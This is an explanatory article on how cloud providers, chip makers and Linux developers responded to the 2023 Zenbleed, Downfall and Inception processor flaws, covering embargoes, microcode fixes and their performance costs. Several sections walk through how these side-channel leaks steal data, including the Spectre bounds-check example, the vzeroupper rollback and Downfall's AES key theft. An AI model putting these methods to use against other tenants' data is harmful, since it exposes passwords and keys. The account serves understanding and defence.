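# How cloud providers responded to the 2023 Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception processor flaws

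## How cloud customers share a processor, and who can repair it

Zenbleed, Downfall and Inception are security flaws in AMD and Intel processors that became public in the summer of 2023. Tavis Ormandy (2023) announced Zenbleed on 24 July in *CVE-2023-20593*, titled with the flaw's number in the common catalogue of vulnerabilities. Downfall and Inception became public on 8 August. Zenbleed leaks the contents of registers, a processor's innermost storage slots, in AMD's Zen 2 chips. Downfall leaks similar data from Intel chips, and Inception misdirects AMD's Zen chips when a piece of code returns to its caller.

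Each flaw could let one program read data that belonged to another program on the same chip. The other program might be a password manager on a laptop, or another company's software in a cloud data centre. *Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) warned that a malicious cloud customer could steal data and credentials from other customers of the same machine. Servers for AI work were among those affected. In *CVE-2023-20593* (2023), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed the G5 family, which pairs graphics processors with chips that had the Zenbleed flaw. How soon customers were safe depended mostly on repairs they could not make themselves.

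### What customers on one server have in common

A cloud provider buys large computers and rents out parts of each one. The physical server, together with the provider's software on it, is called the host. The host runs a hypervisor, software that divides the server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and portion of memory. A customer's virtual machine is called a guest. The hypervisor and the processor together stop one guest from reading another's memory, but guests may still share parts of the processor.

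A server processor contains many cores, each of which can run programs independently. A core usually has its own small, fast level 1 and level 2 caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and several cores share a larger level 3 cache. Each core also contains various buffers and the register file, the physical store behind the registers. Many server chips use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, to run two threads on one core at the same time. The two threads share the core's internal parts, including the register file, as Ormandy points out in *Zenbleed*. Ordinary operations such as copying memory or measuring the length of a piece of text use the wide vector registers in that file, so passwords and encryption keys pass through them too.

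Whether two customers ever share a core depends on how the provider assigns cores. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how AWS does this on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. Most EC2 guests get whole cores for as long as they run. A c5.4xlarge guest, for example, has 16 virtual processors, which are the two threads of each of eight physical cores, and no other customer uses those cores. Some guests do share a level 3 cache with others. AWS also sells cheaper "burstable" guests, for which it commits more processor time than the server has. Two of these can take turns on a core but never run on it at the same time, and the hypervisor clears what the first one left behind before the second starts.

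This is AWS's description of its own service, and other providers may divide their servers differently. A private core also doesn't remove every danger, because the hypervisor sometimes has to run on it to serve the guest. *GDS*, the Linux kernel documentation's page on Downfall (technically called gather data sampling), lists leaks from host to guest as well as between guests.

Customers can pay for a server that they don't share with other customers. On a dedicated server, the provider runs only one customer's virtual machines, but still uses its own hypervisor to manage them. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the machine, without the provider's hypervisor.

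### How discarded work can reveal data

When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value still on its way from memory, the wait may last several hundred clock cycles, according to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018). Meanwhile, the processor saves a checkpoint, guesses which way the program will go and carries on. If the guess was right, it keeps the results. If not, it goes back to the checkpoint and discards the work. Carrying out instructions on a guess and then undoing them is called transient execution.

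Kocher and colleagues illustrate the danger with two lines of code. A program holds a list and accepts a position in that list from an outsider. It checks that the position is not past the end. If the check succeeds, the program fetches the number stored there, multiplies it by 256 and reads a second table at the resulting place. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid positions, which trains the processor to expect that the check will succeed.
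2. The attacker then supplies a position far past the end of the list, chosen so that it falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. The attacker also makes sure that the length of the list is not in the cache, so that the check takes a long time.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and runs ahead. It reads the secret byte, which might be 83, and then reads the second table at place 83 × 256, or 21,248.
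4. The length arrives from memory and the guess turns out to be wrong. The processor discards both reads, and the program never receives the secret.
5. The piece of the table around place 21,248 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible places, finds that one of them is much faster than the rest, and concludes that the byte was 83.

The multiplication spaces the candidates 256 bytes apart, so each possible value of the byte gets its own cache block, which is typically 64 or 128 bytes long. By repeating the procedure with other positions, the attacker can read the victim's memory byte by byte. The rollback after a wrong guess does not restore the cache. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless for security because the rollback restores everything a program is supposed to be able to see.

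Downfall uses the same kind of channel. Leftover data from vector registers reach instructions that the processor will discard, and the attacker recovers the data by timing cache accesses. *Inception*, by Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi, also describes its method as a transient execution attack.

Zenbleed leaks data directly through a register. A wrong guess by the processor triggers the leak, but the fault is in how the processor cleans up afterwards, which leaves stray data in a register that the attacker's program can read. AMD's *Cross-Process Information Leak* explains that a register "may not be written to 0 correctly" and may instead hold data from another process or thread. The attacker doesn't need to time anything, so a defence that only hid traces in the cache would not stop Zenbleed.

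### Who can repair which part

Nobody can replace all the processors in a data centre in a week, but their maker can change how they behave by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside each processor. *Microcode Loading*, from the Xen Project, which develops the open-source hypervisor Xen, compares microcode to firmware and notes that an update can make almost arbitrary changes to the chip, including removing or adding features.

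The chip maker writes the microcode. For the server processors with Zenbleed, AMD lists a microcode version dated 6 June 2023, seven weeks before Ormandy's announcement. AMD also supplies firmware packages to equipment manufacturers, who build them into updates for the BIOS, the software that starts a computer. The package for the same processors is dated 7 November, about five months after the microcode.

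The provider installs the microcode on its hosts and updates the hypervisor. The hypervisor update matters because new microcode can add settings. Intel's fix for Downfall, for example, has a setting that turns the protection off. The Linux kernel documentation tells hypervisor developers to keep that setting away from guests, because a guest could use it to turn the protection off, carry out an attack and turn it on again.

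The customer updates the guest's operating system, which keeps the programs inside one virtual machine apart from each other. In *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities*, Microsoft tells Azure customers that they don't need to update the guest to be safe from other customers, because Microsoft handles that on the host. Customers who let strangers run code inside their own virtual machine do need to act. AWS told customers in its notices on Downfall (*CVE-2022-40982*, 2023) and Inception (*CVE-2023-20569*, 2023) that they didn't need to do anything. Neither notice mentions customers who run strangers' code, although those customers are responsible for keeping programs inside the guest apart.

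A customer cannot install the microcode from inside a virtual machine and has to wait for the provider. Intel explains in its update guidance that loading microcode on one thread also loads it on the other thread of that core, and on some processors it reaches other cores as well. A guest that could load microcode could change the processor for other customers sharing it. In *Virtualization of System Resources*, a chapter of its developer manual, Intel therefore rules out updates in the processor mode in which guests run, and warns of unpredictable behaviour.

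Hypervisors enforce the rule. Software loads microcode by writing to a special control register, and the hypervisor can intercept and drop that write. Beulich's *x86*, a patch for Xen, makes the hypervisor ignore such attempts. VMware's hypervisor, ESX, also refuses and logs that the guest tried. Broadcom's *Microcode patch warning* reproduces the log message for administrators.

The customer cannot reliably check the provider's work from inside a guest either. A Linux guest on an affected Intel processor may report its Downfall status as "Unknown: Dependent on hypervisor status". The microcode version number doesn't prove that the processor has been fixed, because a hypervisor can show the guest whatever number the guest expects. Intel's *Virtualization of System Resources* describes this technique. The customer therefore has to rely on the provider's security bulletin, a public notice that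 describes a flaw, its effect and its fix.

Customers on bare-metal servers do more of the repair themselves. When Intel disclosed another processor flaw in November 2023, AWS said in *CVE-2023-23583* (2023) that it had already applied the new microcode to its affected machines, but it advised bare-metal customers to reboot or to load the microcode through their own operating system. Oracle had made a similar distinction for a group of Intel flaws from 2019, when customers who ran their own hypervisor on a bare-metal server had to follow Intel's recommendations themselves. For Windows machines, Oracle listed a microcode procedure for bare-metal servers and an operating-system procedure for both bare-metal servers and virtual machines.

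| Type of server | Who else is on the machine | Who gets new microcode running | Who updates the customer's operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Other customers and the provider's hypervisor | Provider | Customer |
| Dedicated | The provider's hypervisor | Provider | Customer |
| Bare metal | Nobody, unless the customer lets others in | Customer, by a reboot or through the operating system | Customer |

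### Why some providers hear of a flaw first

A processor fix often needs new microcode and new software that work together, and several companies have to write and test them. If a description of the flaw became public before they finished, attackers could use it before anyone had a defence. Finders and vendors therefore agree on an embargo, a period in which only they and selected partners know about the flaw.

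The three embargoes of 2023 differed greatly in length. Ormandy reported Zenbleed to AMD on 15 May, ten weeks before the announcement. Moghimi reported Downfall to Intel on 24 August 2022, almost a year before it became public. The researchers who found Inception contacted Intel and AMD in February 2023, about six months ahead. They said the delay was for developing and testing fixes that need microcode, in a passage that Semiconductor Engineering reprinted.

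*Embargoed hardware issues*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how Linux developers handle their side of an embargo. The finder or vendor writes to a small security team, which sets up an encrypted mailing list and brings in the programmers whose knowledge the fix requires. Each of them promises to keep the matter confidential. The finder or vendor also lists the other organisations that know about the flaw or should know about it. The participants negotiate a date and then publish the fixes to everyone at once, without advance notice. The Linux developers ask that embargoes last no longer than the technical work requires, and they object to extensions that merely suit the date of a conference talk.

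The rule against advance notice covers only the finished Linux fixes, so a finder or chip maker can still tell a cloud provider about the flaw months earlier. Large providers can get this early notice in several ways. They employ people who work on Linux and on hypervisors, and AWS says that it takes part in the groups that coordinate responses for both. Some also find flaws themselves. Ormandy worked in Google's security team, so someone at Google, which runs its own cloud, knew about Zenbleed before AMD did. A small provider without such specialists has less to offer the people who write the fix, and telling each additional provider adds to the risk of a leak.

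This practice goes back to Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Kocher and colleagues had contacted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as the chip makers, and AWS says it had protected its whole infrastructure before the announcement. Data Center Dynamics reported that smaller clouds learned of the flaws along with the public. Linode (2018) lacked information from the hardware makers, so it worked with Scaleway, Packet and OVH to share what they knew.

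Some evidence points to early notice in 2023 too. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, opened its internal entry on Zenbleed, *CVE-2023-20593 hw* (2023), on 27 June, almost four weeks before the announcement, and the entry already contained the description that AMD would later publish. Despite the head start, the first security advisory in that entry for Red Hat's own business systems is dated 22 August, 29 days after Zenbleed became public. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, had released the new microcode by the day of the announcement, according to an impatient user's comment in Red Hat's entry.

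## Zenbleed: leaked registers in AMD Zen 2 processors

Zenbleed affects every AMD processor with the Zen 2 design. In data centres, the affected chips are the EPYC 7002 series, codenamed Rome. Ormandy also lists Threadripper workstation chips and many Ryzen desktop and laptop chips, including some in the 5000 and 7020 series, whose model numbers could be mistaken for those of a newer design. The flaw comes from a shortcut these chips use to avoid storing zeros.

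### How a register picks up another program's data

A program refers to its vector registers by fixed names. On Zen 2, the register YMM0 holds 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Instructions that handle only 128 bits use its lower half, which is named XMM0. The register file is a pool of storage slots, and a register allocation table records which slot each name currently refers to. The assurance company LRQA gives the example of a program that swaps the contents of two registers. The processor almost certainly exchanges the two names without moving any data, which engineers call register renaming.

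A register full of zeros doesn't need a slot, because the processor can record the zeros by setting a marker in the table, called the z-bit. Each half of a YMM register has its own marker. To carry out the instruction vzeroupper, which sets the upper halves of all the vector registers to zero, the processor only has to set the markers and release the slots.

Programs use vzeroupper to clear the upper halves of registers, which avoids a delay when they mix older 128-bit instructions with newer 256-bit ones. If the upper halves still contain data, each switch takes about 100 clock cycles, according to AMD's programming guide, as quoted by Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos.

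The leak occurs when the processor runs vzeroupper on a wrong guess:

1. The processor makes a guess at a branch and runs ahead into a vzeroupper instruction.
2. The processor marks the upper halves of the registers as zero and releases their slots.
3. Other software on the same core can now take over a released slot and put its own data there.
4. The guess turns out to be wrong, so the processor removes the zero markers to restore the registers.
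5. The upper half of a register now points to a slot that no longer belongs to it. The program reads the register in the ordinary way and gets 16 bytes of somebody else's data.

Ormandy compares this to use-after-free, a common software error in which a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps the address and later reads whatever is there.

The rollback goes wrong only in the rare case that three things reach the core's vector unit at the same moment: the mispredicted vzeroupper, a register rename, and an instruction that uses a shortcut for registers whose upper half is zero. Ducklin suspects that ordinary programs seldom run vzeroupper in a way that the processor must undo, which would explain why nobody noticed the flaw for years. It can still happen by accident. Xen's *x86/AMD* (2023), the hypervisor project's advisory on Zenbleed, warns of a very low probability that a program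 will calculate with the wrong data.

### What leaks, and how fast

Text passes through the vector registers because they let a program examine many characters at once. In the C programming language, text ends with a zero byte, so a program finds the text's length by looking for that byte. In the GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, the function that does this compares 32 bytes with zero in one step, finds the first match, and then runs vzeroupper. Passwords go through the same steps as any other text. According to Xen's advisory, data that a program encrypts with the processor's built-in encryption instructions also passes through these registers.

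The effect depends on the software. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, said that OpenBSD uses these instructions less than Linux or Windows do. He called the impact on systems with the GNU library "HUGE", in remarks reproduced on a site about OpenBSD's security.

Virtual machines don't prevent the leak, because everything that runs on a core shares its register file. The attacker's program only reads its own register, so the hypervisor has no forbidden access to block. Ormandy says turning off SMT isn't enough either. That removes the second thread, but the leftover data can also come from more privileged software on the core, such as the hypervisor, according to Xen's advisory.

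The attacker can't choose what to steal. The 16-byte fragments arrive in no useful order, so the attacker has to collect many of them and search for something valuable. Ormandy's fastest version of the attack leaks "about 30 kb per core, per second". A small "b" normally stands for bits, which would make 3,750 bytes a second, or about 230 fragments. Ducklin takes the figure to mean 30,000 bytes, or almost 1,900 fragments, but doesn't explain why. Programmers often write "kb" for kilobytes, so Ducklin may well be right, but Ormandy's write-up doesn't settle it, which leaves any estimate uncertain by a factor of eight.

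Either rate is dangerous because a 12-character password fits into one fragment, and Ormandy's demonstration program was fast enough to reconstruct keys and passwords as users logged in. A FreeBSD user who tried it saw readable text leaking, including JavaScript code. Ormandy knew of no reliable way to detect an attack, since it requires no special privileges or calls to the operating system.

People disagreed about how serious Zenbleed was. AMD rated the flaw as medium. Cloudflare reported an initial severity score of 6.5 out of 10, explaining that the precise timing is difficult to achieve without native code, meaning a program compiled for the processor. Tom's Hardware reported that a web page could carry out the attack with JavaScript, while LRQA described this only as a possibility. Whether JavaScript is enough matters little to cloud providers, because anyone who rents a virtual machine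 can run native code on it. MarcB, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, tried the demonstration program and put Zenbleed on the level of Meltdown.

### How Ormandy found the flaw

Ormandy found Zenbleed by fuzzing, which means running many randomly generated tests and looking for faults. In ordinary software, a crash usually reveals a fault. But random instructions can cause a crash even when the processor works correctly, so Ormandy needed another way to detect processor faults.

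Others had already proposed two solutions. One pairs each random instruction with its opposite, such as an addition with a subtraction, and checks that the processor returns to its starting state. Such tests are very complicated to generate for the large instruction set of AMD and Intel chips. The other runs the same program on a second processor or a simulator and compares the results.

Ormandy's method, "oracle serialization", needs only one processor. It takes a random program and makes a second version with barriers between the instructions. The barriers make the processor finish earlier instructions before starting later ones, and stop it from executing instructions speculatively, before it has determined that they are needed. The second version may be much slower, but both should produce the same result. If they don't, the processor has probably made a mistake in reordering instructions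 or executing them speculatively. Ormandy first found Zenbleed through a mismatch of this kind.

Random programs alone would rarely have hit the right combination of instructions. Software fuzzers choose better tests by recording which parts of a program each test reaches, but there is no real equivalent for processors. Ormandy instead used the chip's performance counters, which count internal events, and favoured tests that triggered interesting ones. This is how the fuzzer found the shortcut for half-empty registers, which Ormandy had not programmed it to look for.

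Chip makers also fuzz their own products extensively. Ormandy, who has no background in electrical engineering, thought a fresh perspective might have helped him find the flaw. *Lost and Found in Speculation* (2024), a paper on detecting such flaws before manufacture, cites Zenbleed as evidence that fuzzing works on designs as large as a commercial processor.

### From the report to an early disclosure

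Google included a dated timeline with Ormandy's demonstration program. A reader copied the timeline into Peter_Brosdahl's forum thread, *Zenbleed Is a Vulnerability That Affects All AMD Zen 2 Processors*. The table combines that timeline with the date of the Linux fix from the kernel's *ChangeLog 5.4.250* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May | Google's processor tests produce an anomalous result |
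| 15 May | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 17 May | AMD confirms that it can reproduce the flaw |
| 19 May | Google begins to notify the major kernel and hypervisor makers |
| 23 May | AMD sends Google beta microcode for Rome server chips |
| 24 May | Google confirms that the microcode works |
| 30 May | AMD tells Google that it has sent partners a security notice |
| 15 July | Borislav Petkov of AMD writes the Linux fix |
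| 20 July | AMD publishes patches before the agreed date |
| 21 July | Google proposes a private warning to the major Linux distributions |
| 24 July | Ormandy announces the flaw, and Linux releases its fix |

A working fix for server chips therefore existed nine days after Google's report. The timeline doesn't name the companies that received early notice. Red Hat was probably one of them, because the entry it opened on 27 June is also labelled AMD-SN-7008, and "SN" is the timeline's abbreviation for AMD's security notice.

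The embargo should have lasted until 8 August, when Downfall and Inception became public. Xen's advisory attributes the early disclosure to Ormandy, who "chose to publish details ahead of this timeline". In Google's timeline, AMD published first. The two accounts are compatible, because AMD released patches 19 days early and Ormandy published four days after that. A later Google summary of Zenbleed and Downfall (Google, 2023) dates the fix to 19 July, a day earlier than in the timeline.

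The public learned of the flaw only 15 days early, if Xen's date of 8 August for the agreed disclosure is right. AMD planned the desktop firmware for the last months of the year, so it would still have been missing on 8 August. The early release therefore mattered less than LRQA suggested. LRQA thought that AMD might have published several months ahead of the agreed date, and that this was why the announcement came three to four months before the remaining patches.

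### Two ways to stop the leak

The microcode update corrects the fault itself. According to Google, it makes the processor properly wipe the register when running vzeroupper. Administrators can load the update without rebooting the machine, according to Xen's advisory.

The alternative is to set a control bit, bit 9 of a processor setting named DE_CFG. Programmers call it a "chicken bit" because it turns off a feature that people fear is unsafe. Cloudflare explains that it stops the processor from running instructions such as vzeroupper before it knows whether they are needed. Ducklin offered the same explanation, but only as a guess, because public documentation of the setting is poor. The FreeBSD user reported that setting the bit stopped the leak instantly. Xen's developers mention a third option, turning off the newer vector instructions, but advise against it for anyone who can use the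 microcode or the control bit, because it slows the system significantly.

Google called the microcode's effect on performance "statistically insignificant", though it gave no measurements. In an LWN comment titled *Microcode version check vs code update*, akostadinov (2024) reported that a six-core Ryzen 5 3600 became 1 to 1.5 per cent slower in multi-threaded tests after the update, but this result comes from only one machine and one benchmark.

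In *AMD Zenbleed Vulnerability Fix Tested*, Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware tested two desktop chips, the Ryzen 5 3600 and the 16-core Ryzen 9 3950X, with the control bit off and on.

| Test | Approximate slowdown with the control bit on |
|---|---|
| Overall multi-threaded performance | 1% (3950X), 2.2% (3600) |
| Video encoding with x264 | 10% |
| Video encoding with SVT-HEVC | 16% (3950X) |
| Image rendering with C-Ray | 16% |
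| Molecular simulation with NAMD | 9% |
| Five games | Less than 1% |

A few programs ran faster with the bit on, by as much as 5.7 per cent. Turning off a speed feature shouldn't normally do that, so these gains may be chance, as may some of the smaller losses. The tests covered neither server chips nor AI software, but they show that the slowdown depends heavily on the program. A customer who encodes video all day could lose much more speed than the average of 1 or 2 per cent.

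Alcorn expected AMD's microcode to set the same control bit, in which case the two fixes would have about the same effect on performance. Petkov's Linux fix, *x86/cpu/amd*, suggests otherwise. It sets the bit only if the microcode is too old and clears it if the new microcode is present, so the new microcode must work without the bit. Inside a virtual machine, the code does nothing, which leaves the repair to the host.

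Developers also made mistakes with the control bit. Xen's first patch accidentally changed other bits in the same setting. The project corrected it a week later but couldn't tell what effect the error had, because the contents of the setting are "not generally known". Linux had a similar problem in 2024. Allen explains in *x86/CPU/AMD* that a reorganisation of the code had removed a check, so loading microcode on a running machine could set the bit on processors that weren't Zen 2. In 2025 Andrew Cooper corrected *x86/cpu/amd* again, because its list of safe microcode versions covered whole ranges of chip models, although each version belongs to one exact revision of a chip. He thought this had probably affected only pre-production chips.

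### Why server chips came first

On the day of the announcement, owners of Rome servers could install new microcode through the operating system. Most owners of desktop and laptop chips had to wait for a BIOS update. AMD first planned the firmware for these updates for the end of 2023, but the dates slipped. Its bulletin now lists firmware packages for Threadripper from November 2023 to January 2024, for laptops in January and February 2024, and for desktops in February and March. The last date in the bulletin, for an embedded Ryzen chip, is 15 April 2024, almost nine months after the announcement.

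AMD's bulletin doesn't give a reason for this order. Alcorn suggested that the danger to cloud providers might explain it, since their customers run unknown programs side by side on the same processors. AMD also offered the Rome microcode on its own, while for the other chips its bulletin recommended BIOS updates, which owners had to get from the equipment manufacturers.

Writing the microcode may not have been the main obstacle. Petkov's fix already listed safe version numbers for desktop and laptop chips in July 2023, and the FreeBSD user noticed that AMD seemed to have assigned numbers for every affected model. AMD could have assigned them before finishing or testing the updates. By the same user's account, fixes were already available for some non-server chips, including Threadripper 3000 chips, which are close relatives of Rome, and the Ryzen 7020 laptop series.

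The July microcode fixed the EPYC machines at MarcB's company but not its small servers, which ran on Ryzen PRO 3000 chips. Until the firmware arrived, anyone with such servers had to use the control bit and accept the slowdown.

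## Downfall: leaked vector data in Intel processors

Downfall (CVE-2022-40982) comes from a shortcut for reading scattered data, which Intel built into four generations of server processors. Daniel Moghimi of the University of California San Diego discovered the flaw and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023.

### How the gather instruction leaks old data

Programs often need values scattered across memory. A shop's software, for example, might need the prices of eight products from different places in a long list. It can read them one by one, or it can use a gather instruction, which takes the list's address and eight positions and puts the eight prices side by side in one vector register. The program can also supply a mask that marks positions to skip. The widest version collects 16 four-byte values.

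Gather would save little time if the processor simply made the eight reads in turn. Moghimi describes several ways to speed it up. The processor can make the reads in parallel and ahead of time, take several values from one cache block, and keep the values it has already collected if something interrupts it. These tricks work best with a buffer that holds data temporarily, and an Intel patent describes keeping partial results in this way. Moghimi wondered whether gather could pick up another program's data from such a buffer, and found that it can:

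1. The attacker's program starts a slow read from memory, which gives the processor time to run ahead.
2. The program runs a gather instruction that cannot get its data normally, for instance because the program has no permission to read the address.
3. The processor passes old contents of the buffer to the next instructions. These contents may belong to another program on the same core.
4. The next instructions use the old data to choose which parts of a table to read. The processor discards this work, but the attacker recovers the data by timing the cache, as in the Spectre example.

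A forbidden address makes the leak easier but isn't necessary. Moghimi also got data from ordinary addresses by making the processor wait longer in step 1. This could matter for web browsers, which don't let JavaScript choose forbidden addresses. But Moghimi (2023) says on the Downfall website that a working browser attack would need more research.

A program can leak data without using gather. Moghimi generated test programs for the processor's memory instructions and ran each for two seconds while running the attack on the other thread of the core. Of the 15,523 tests that ran without an error, 47 per cent leaked data. The leaky instructions include wide vector reads, the built-in encryption instructions, and the fast copy instruction used for many ordinary memory copies. Plain reads and writes don't leak directly, but data from plain reads can still leak because the operating system regularly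 saves and restores a program's registers, using instructions that do leak.

Transynther, an existing tool for finding such flaws, had missed Downfall partly because it never generated a gather instruction. When Moghimi changed it to test only gather, it found the leak within 1,000 tests.

### Why earlier defences failed, and how fast data leaked

Intel had already dealt with several similar leaks from other buffers. Newer chips had hardware fixes, and older ones relied on commands that empty the buffers when the processor switches between programs. Moghimi tried these commands on four processors, including two that Intel considered immune to the earlier leaks. Data still leaked on all four because the commands don't empty the buffer that gather uses.

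To measure the speed, Moghimi had two programs cooperate. One kept loading known data and the other collected what leaked. The best results varied enormously:

| Processor | Type | Best rate, bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Core i7-1165G7 (Tiger Lake) | Laptop | 5,870 |
| Xeon Gold 6230 (Cascade Lake) | Server | 2,570 |
| Core i7-8650U (Kaby Lake) | Laptop | 70 |
| Xeon Silver 4314 (Ice Lake) | Server | 58 |

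Moghimi tuned the attack for the Tiger Lake chip and didn't investigate why it was so much slower on Ice Lake. An attacker who tuned it for Ice Lake might do better, so the low figure isn't good evidence that servers with that chip are safe.

### What Moghimi stole

Only one of the paper's attacks stole data from another virtual machine. Moghimi ran two virtual machines on a single core, one on each thread. The victim machine used OpenSSL, a common encryption program, to encrypt random data with AES, a standard encryption method. AES derives a series of "round keys" from the secret key and loads them again for every block of data. The random data changed while the keys stayed the same, so a value that appeared repeatedly was probably part of a key.

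The attacker collected eight-byte fragments for ten seconds, threw away those that appeared fewer than 16 times, and combined the rest. This left between 100 and 200 candidates on average for a 128-bit key and about 65,000 for a 256-bit key, few enough for a desktop computer to check easily. In tests with 100 keys, Moghimi recovered every 128-bit key and 86 per cent of the 256-bit keys on the first attempt, and the others by repeating the attack. Constantin-Sukul, Gammelgaard and colleagues have since explored the same technique against encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

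Moghimi doesn't name the processor used for the key theft, and ten seconds may not be enough on one that leaks as slowly as the Ice Lake processor did. The attack also requires the victim and the attacker to share a core. A provider that gives each guest whole cores, as AWS does for most of its guests, never puts two customers on the same core at once.

In the second theft, an ordinary program took data from the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, on the same machine. It relied on the fast copy instruction, which on the Tiger Lake chip fetches up to 128 bytes more than requested, even when the requested length is zero. If an attacker can make the kernel attempt a zero-length copy from a chosen address, the data there enters the leaky buffer.

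Moghimi added a small module to the kernel that made such copies on request. The attacker then recovered 238 bytes of the text that identifies the Linux version in 1.37 seconds on average. The Linux source code contains 25,992 calls to the standard copy function, but Moghimi did not determine how many of them an attacker could exploit in the same way. Without the added module, the attack might be much harder.

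Moghimi also used the flaw to feed data to the victim, in a technique called gather value injection. The attacker fills the buffer with false positions, which the victim's gather instruction picks up. The victim then briefly reads the wrong part of its memory and leaves traces in the cache. The technique leaked 8,734 bytes a second on the Tiger Lake chip. Moghimi had written the victim program for the test and arranged its memory to make the leak more efficient, so real programs would probably leak more slowly.

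The last target was SGX, an Intel feature that protects part of a program in an "enclave" that even the operating system cannot read. Moghimi attacked an enclave on the Kaby Lake laptop chip, with the latest microcode installed and SMT turned off. The attacker controlled the operating system, which SGX should withstand, and repeatedly interrupted the enclave at the same point. Each interruption made the processor save and restore the enclave's registers, which put their contents into the leaky buffer. Moghimi recovered the enclave's sealing key by collecting data for ten seconds per quarter of the key, but sometimes had to try again.

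Enclaves use sealing keys to encrypt the data they store on disk. One of these keys also protects the system that remote users rely on to check that an enclave is genuine, so stealing it undermines that check. SGX remains available on server chips, but Moghimi demonstrated the key theft only on a laptop chip.

None of the experiments took data from a hypervisor, but the Linux kernel documentation and *x86/Intel* (2023), the Xen hypervisor project's advisory on Downfall, both warn of such leaks. Moghimi's tests support the warning. On all four chips, old data survived when one thread switched from one piece of software to another, as a thread does when it moves between a guest and the hypervisor.

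Intel and Moghimi disagreed about how practical the attack was. In a statement published in TechTarget's *Google unveils 'Downfall' attacks, vulnerability in Intel chips*, Intel described it as very complex to carry out outside a laboratory. Moghimi called it "highly practical" and developed an attack that stole OpenSSL keys in only two weeks. Two weeks of an expert's time is little for a determined attacker, but the attacker would still need to run code on the same core as a worthwhile victim.

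### Which server chips have the flaw

Intel (2025) lists the Skylake, Cascade Lake, Cooper Lake and Ice Lake generations of Xeon server chips as needing new microcode for Downfall, along with the Xeon E-2300 series for smaller servers. The older Haswell and Broadwell server chips don't have the flaw, and neither does Sapphire Rapids, the generation after Ice Lake.

Moghimi reports that Sapphire Rapids' protection from Downfall seems to be a side effect of substantial design changes Intel made for other reasons. The new generation didn't help many cloud customers at the time. Larabel (2023) pointed out in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact* that Ice Lake was still Intel's latest server generation at the start of 2023, so data centres had many affected chips. Moghimi's first tests on AMD's Zen 2 chips, which have the Zenbleed flaw, found no sign of Downfall.

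### Almost a year of secrecy

Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel on 24 August 2022, and Intel asked for an embargo until August 2023. With Moghimi's permission, Intel shared the paper with other processor and software makers so they could assess their own products. The embargo ended on 8 August 2023, 349 days after the report, when Intel published its advisory on the flaw, *2023.3 IPU* (2023). Xen and the Linux developers released their own material the same day. Moghimi spoke at the Black Hat conference on 9 August and at USENIX Security on 11 August.

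Some software makers had prepared well before that. The change in the Linux kernel documentation's *gather_data_sampling.rst* is dated 12 July, and Red Hat's *Bug 2223949 (CVE-2022-40982, Downfall)* is dated 19 July. Linux programmers therefore had at least a few weeks to work on their part, but these dates don't show when Intel first had working microcode.

In the advisory, Intel justifies the delay only by the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is available. This doesn't explain why the fix took almost a year, when AMD had working Zenbleed microcode for server chips nine days after Google's report. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because Intel had to cover many more processor generations and its fix could slow programs down considerably. Intel may also have held the fix for its third Intel Platform Update of 2023, as the "IPU" in the advisory's title suggests.

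Others suspected less technical reasons for the timing. One reader of Tom's Hardware thought the announcement had been delayed until the August conferences. Another, ikjadoon, noted that if the embargo had ended a year earlier, Intel would have had no unaffected server chips to sell. Neither offered evidence that these considerations influenced the date.

According to Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo*, customers had made a similar accusation in an earlier lawsuit, claiming that Intel kept a flaw secret until after the 2017 holiday season so that it could go on selling affected processors. The court later decided that the customers had given up this argument and were objecting only to sales during "a normal and reasonable embargo". It dismissed their remaining claims, but said it was not setting a standard length for embargoes.

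### The fix and the ways around it

The microcode update stops the processor from passing unconfirmed results of a gather instruction to later instructions. The buffer may still contain another program's data, but the attacker's next instructions no longer receive it. Most systems can load the update through the operating system, but Intel recommends putting it in the firmware of servers that use SGX. Intel also planned to renew the basis on which SGX proves that an enclave is genuine, so that users can tell whether a machine has the fix.

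Moghimi considered several alternatives:

- Turning off SMT would not be enough, as with Zenbleed, and it would be expensive, since SMT can make a computer 30 per cent faster.
- Removing gather from the processor would break programs that rely on it.
- Rewriting software to avoid the leaky instructions would fail if programmers missed any of them.

The new microcode turns the protection on by default. Because the fix slows some programs, Intel included a control bit that turns the protection off. A second bit locks it on. In Linux, an administrator can turn the protection off with a start-up option. Red Hat's *Gather Data Sampling vulnerability (GDS)* suggests considering this only after a careful risk analysis, for example on a machine that doesn't serve several customers or run untrusted programs. Microsoft (2023) at first explained how to turn the protection off in Windows, but removed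 the instructions on 1 September because the option was no longer available.

Intel expected that many customters might turn the protection off, and told those in public clouds to ask their provider whether they could. Moghimi advised against turning it off, even for people whose programs never use gather, because the attacker's own program runs the gather instruction and the victim's data reaches the buffer through ordinary memory copies. A provider that turned the protection off to speed up one customer's work could therefore expose other customers on the same core.

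On machines without the new microcode, Linux can instead turn off AVX, the family of vector instructions that includes gather. The developer who added this option called it a "*big* hammer" in a message quoted in LWN's *Another round of speculative-execution vulnerabilities* (2023). The processor still reports that AVX exists, so programs may fail if they don't also check whether the operating system allows it. Even programs that check properly lose the speed of the wide vector instructions.

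### How much speed the fix costs

Intel estimated that some workloads could slow by up to 50 per cent. Ubuntu's *GDS Downfall* says most would lose very little performance because they rarely use gather instructions, but lists machine learning and high-performance computing as exceptions.

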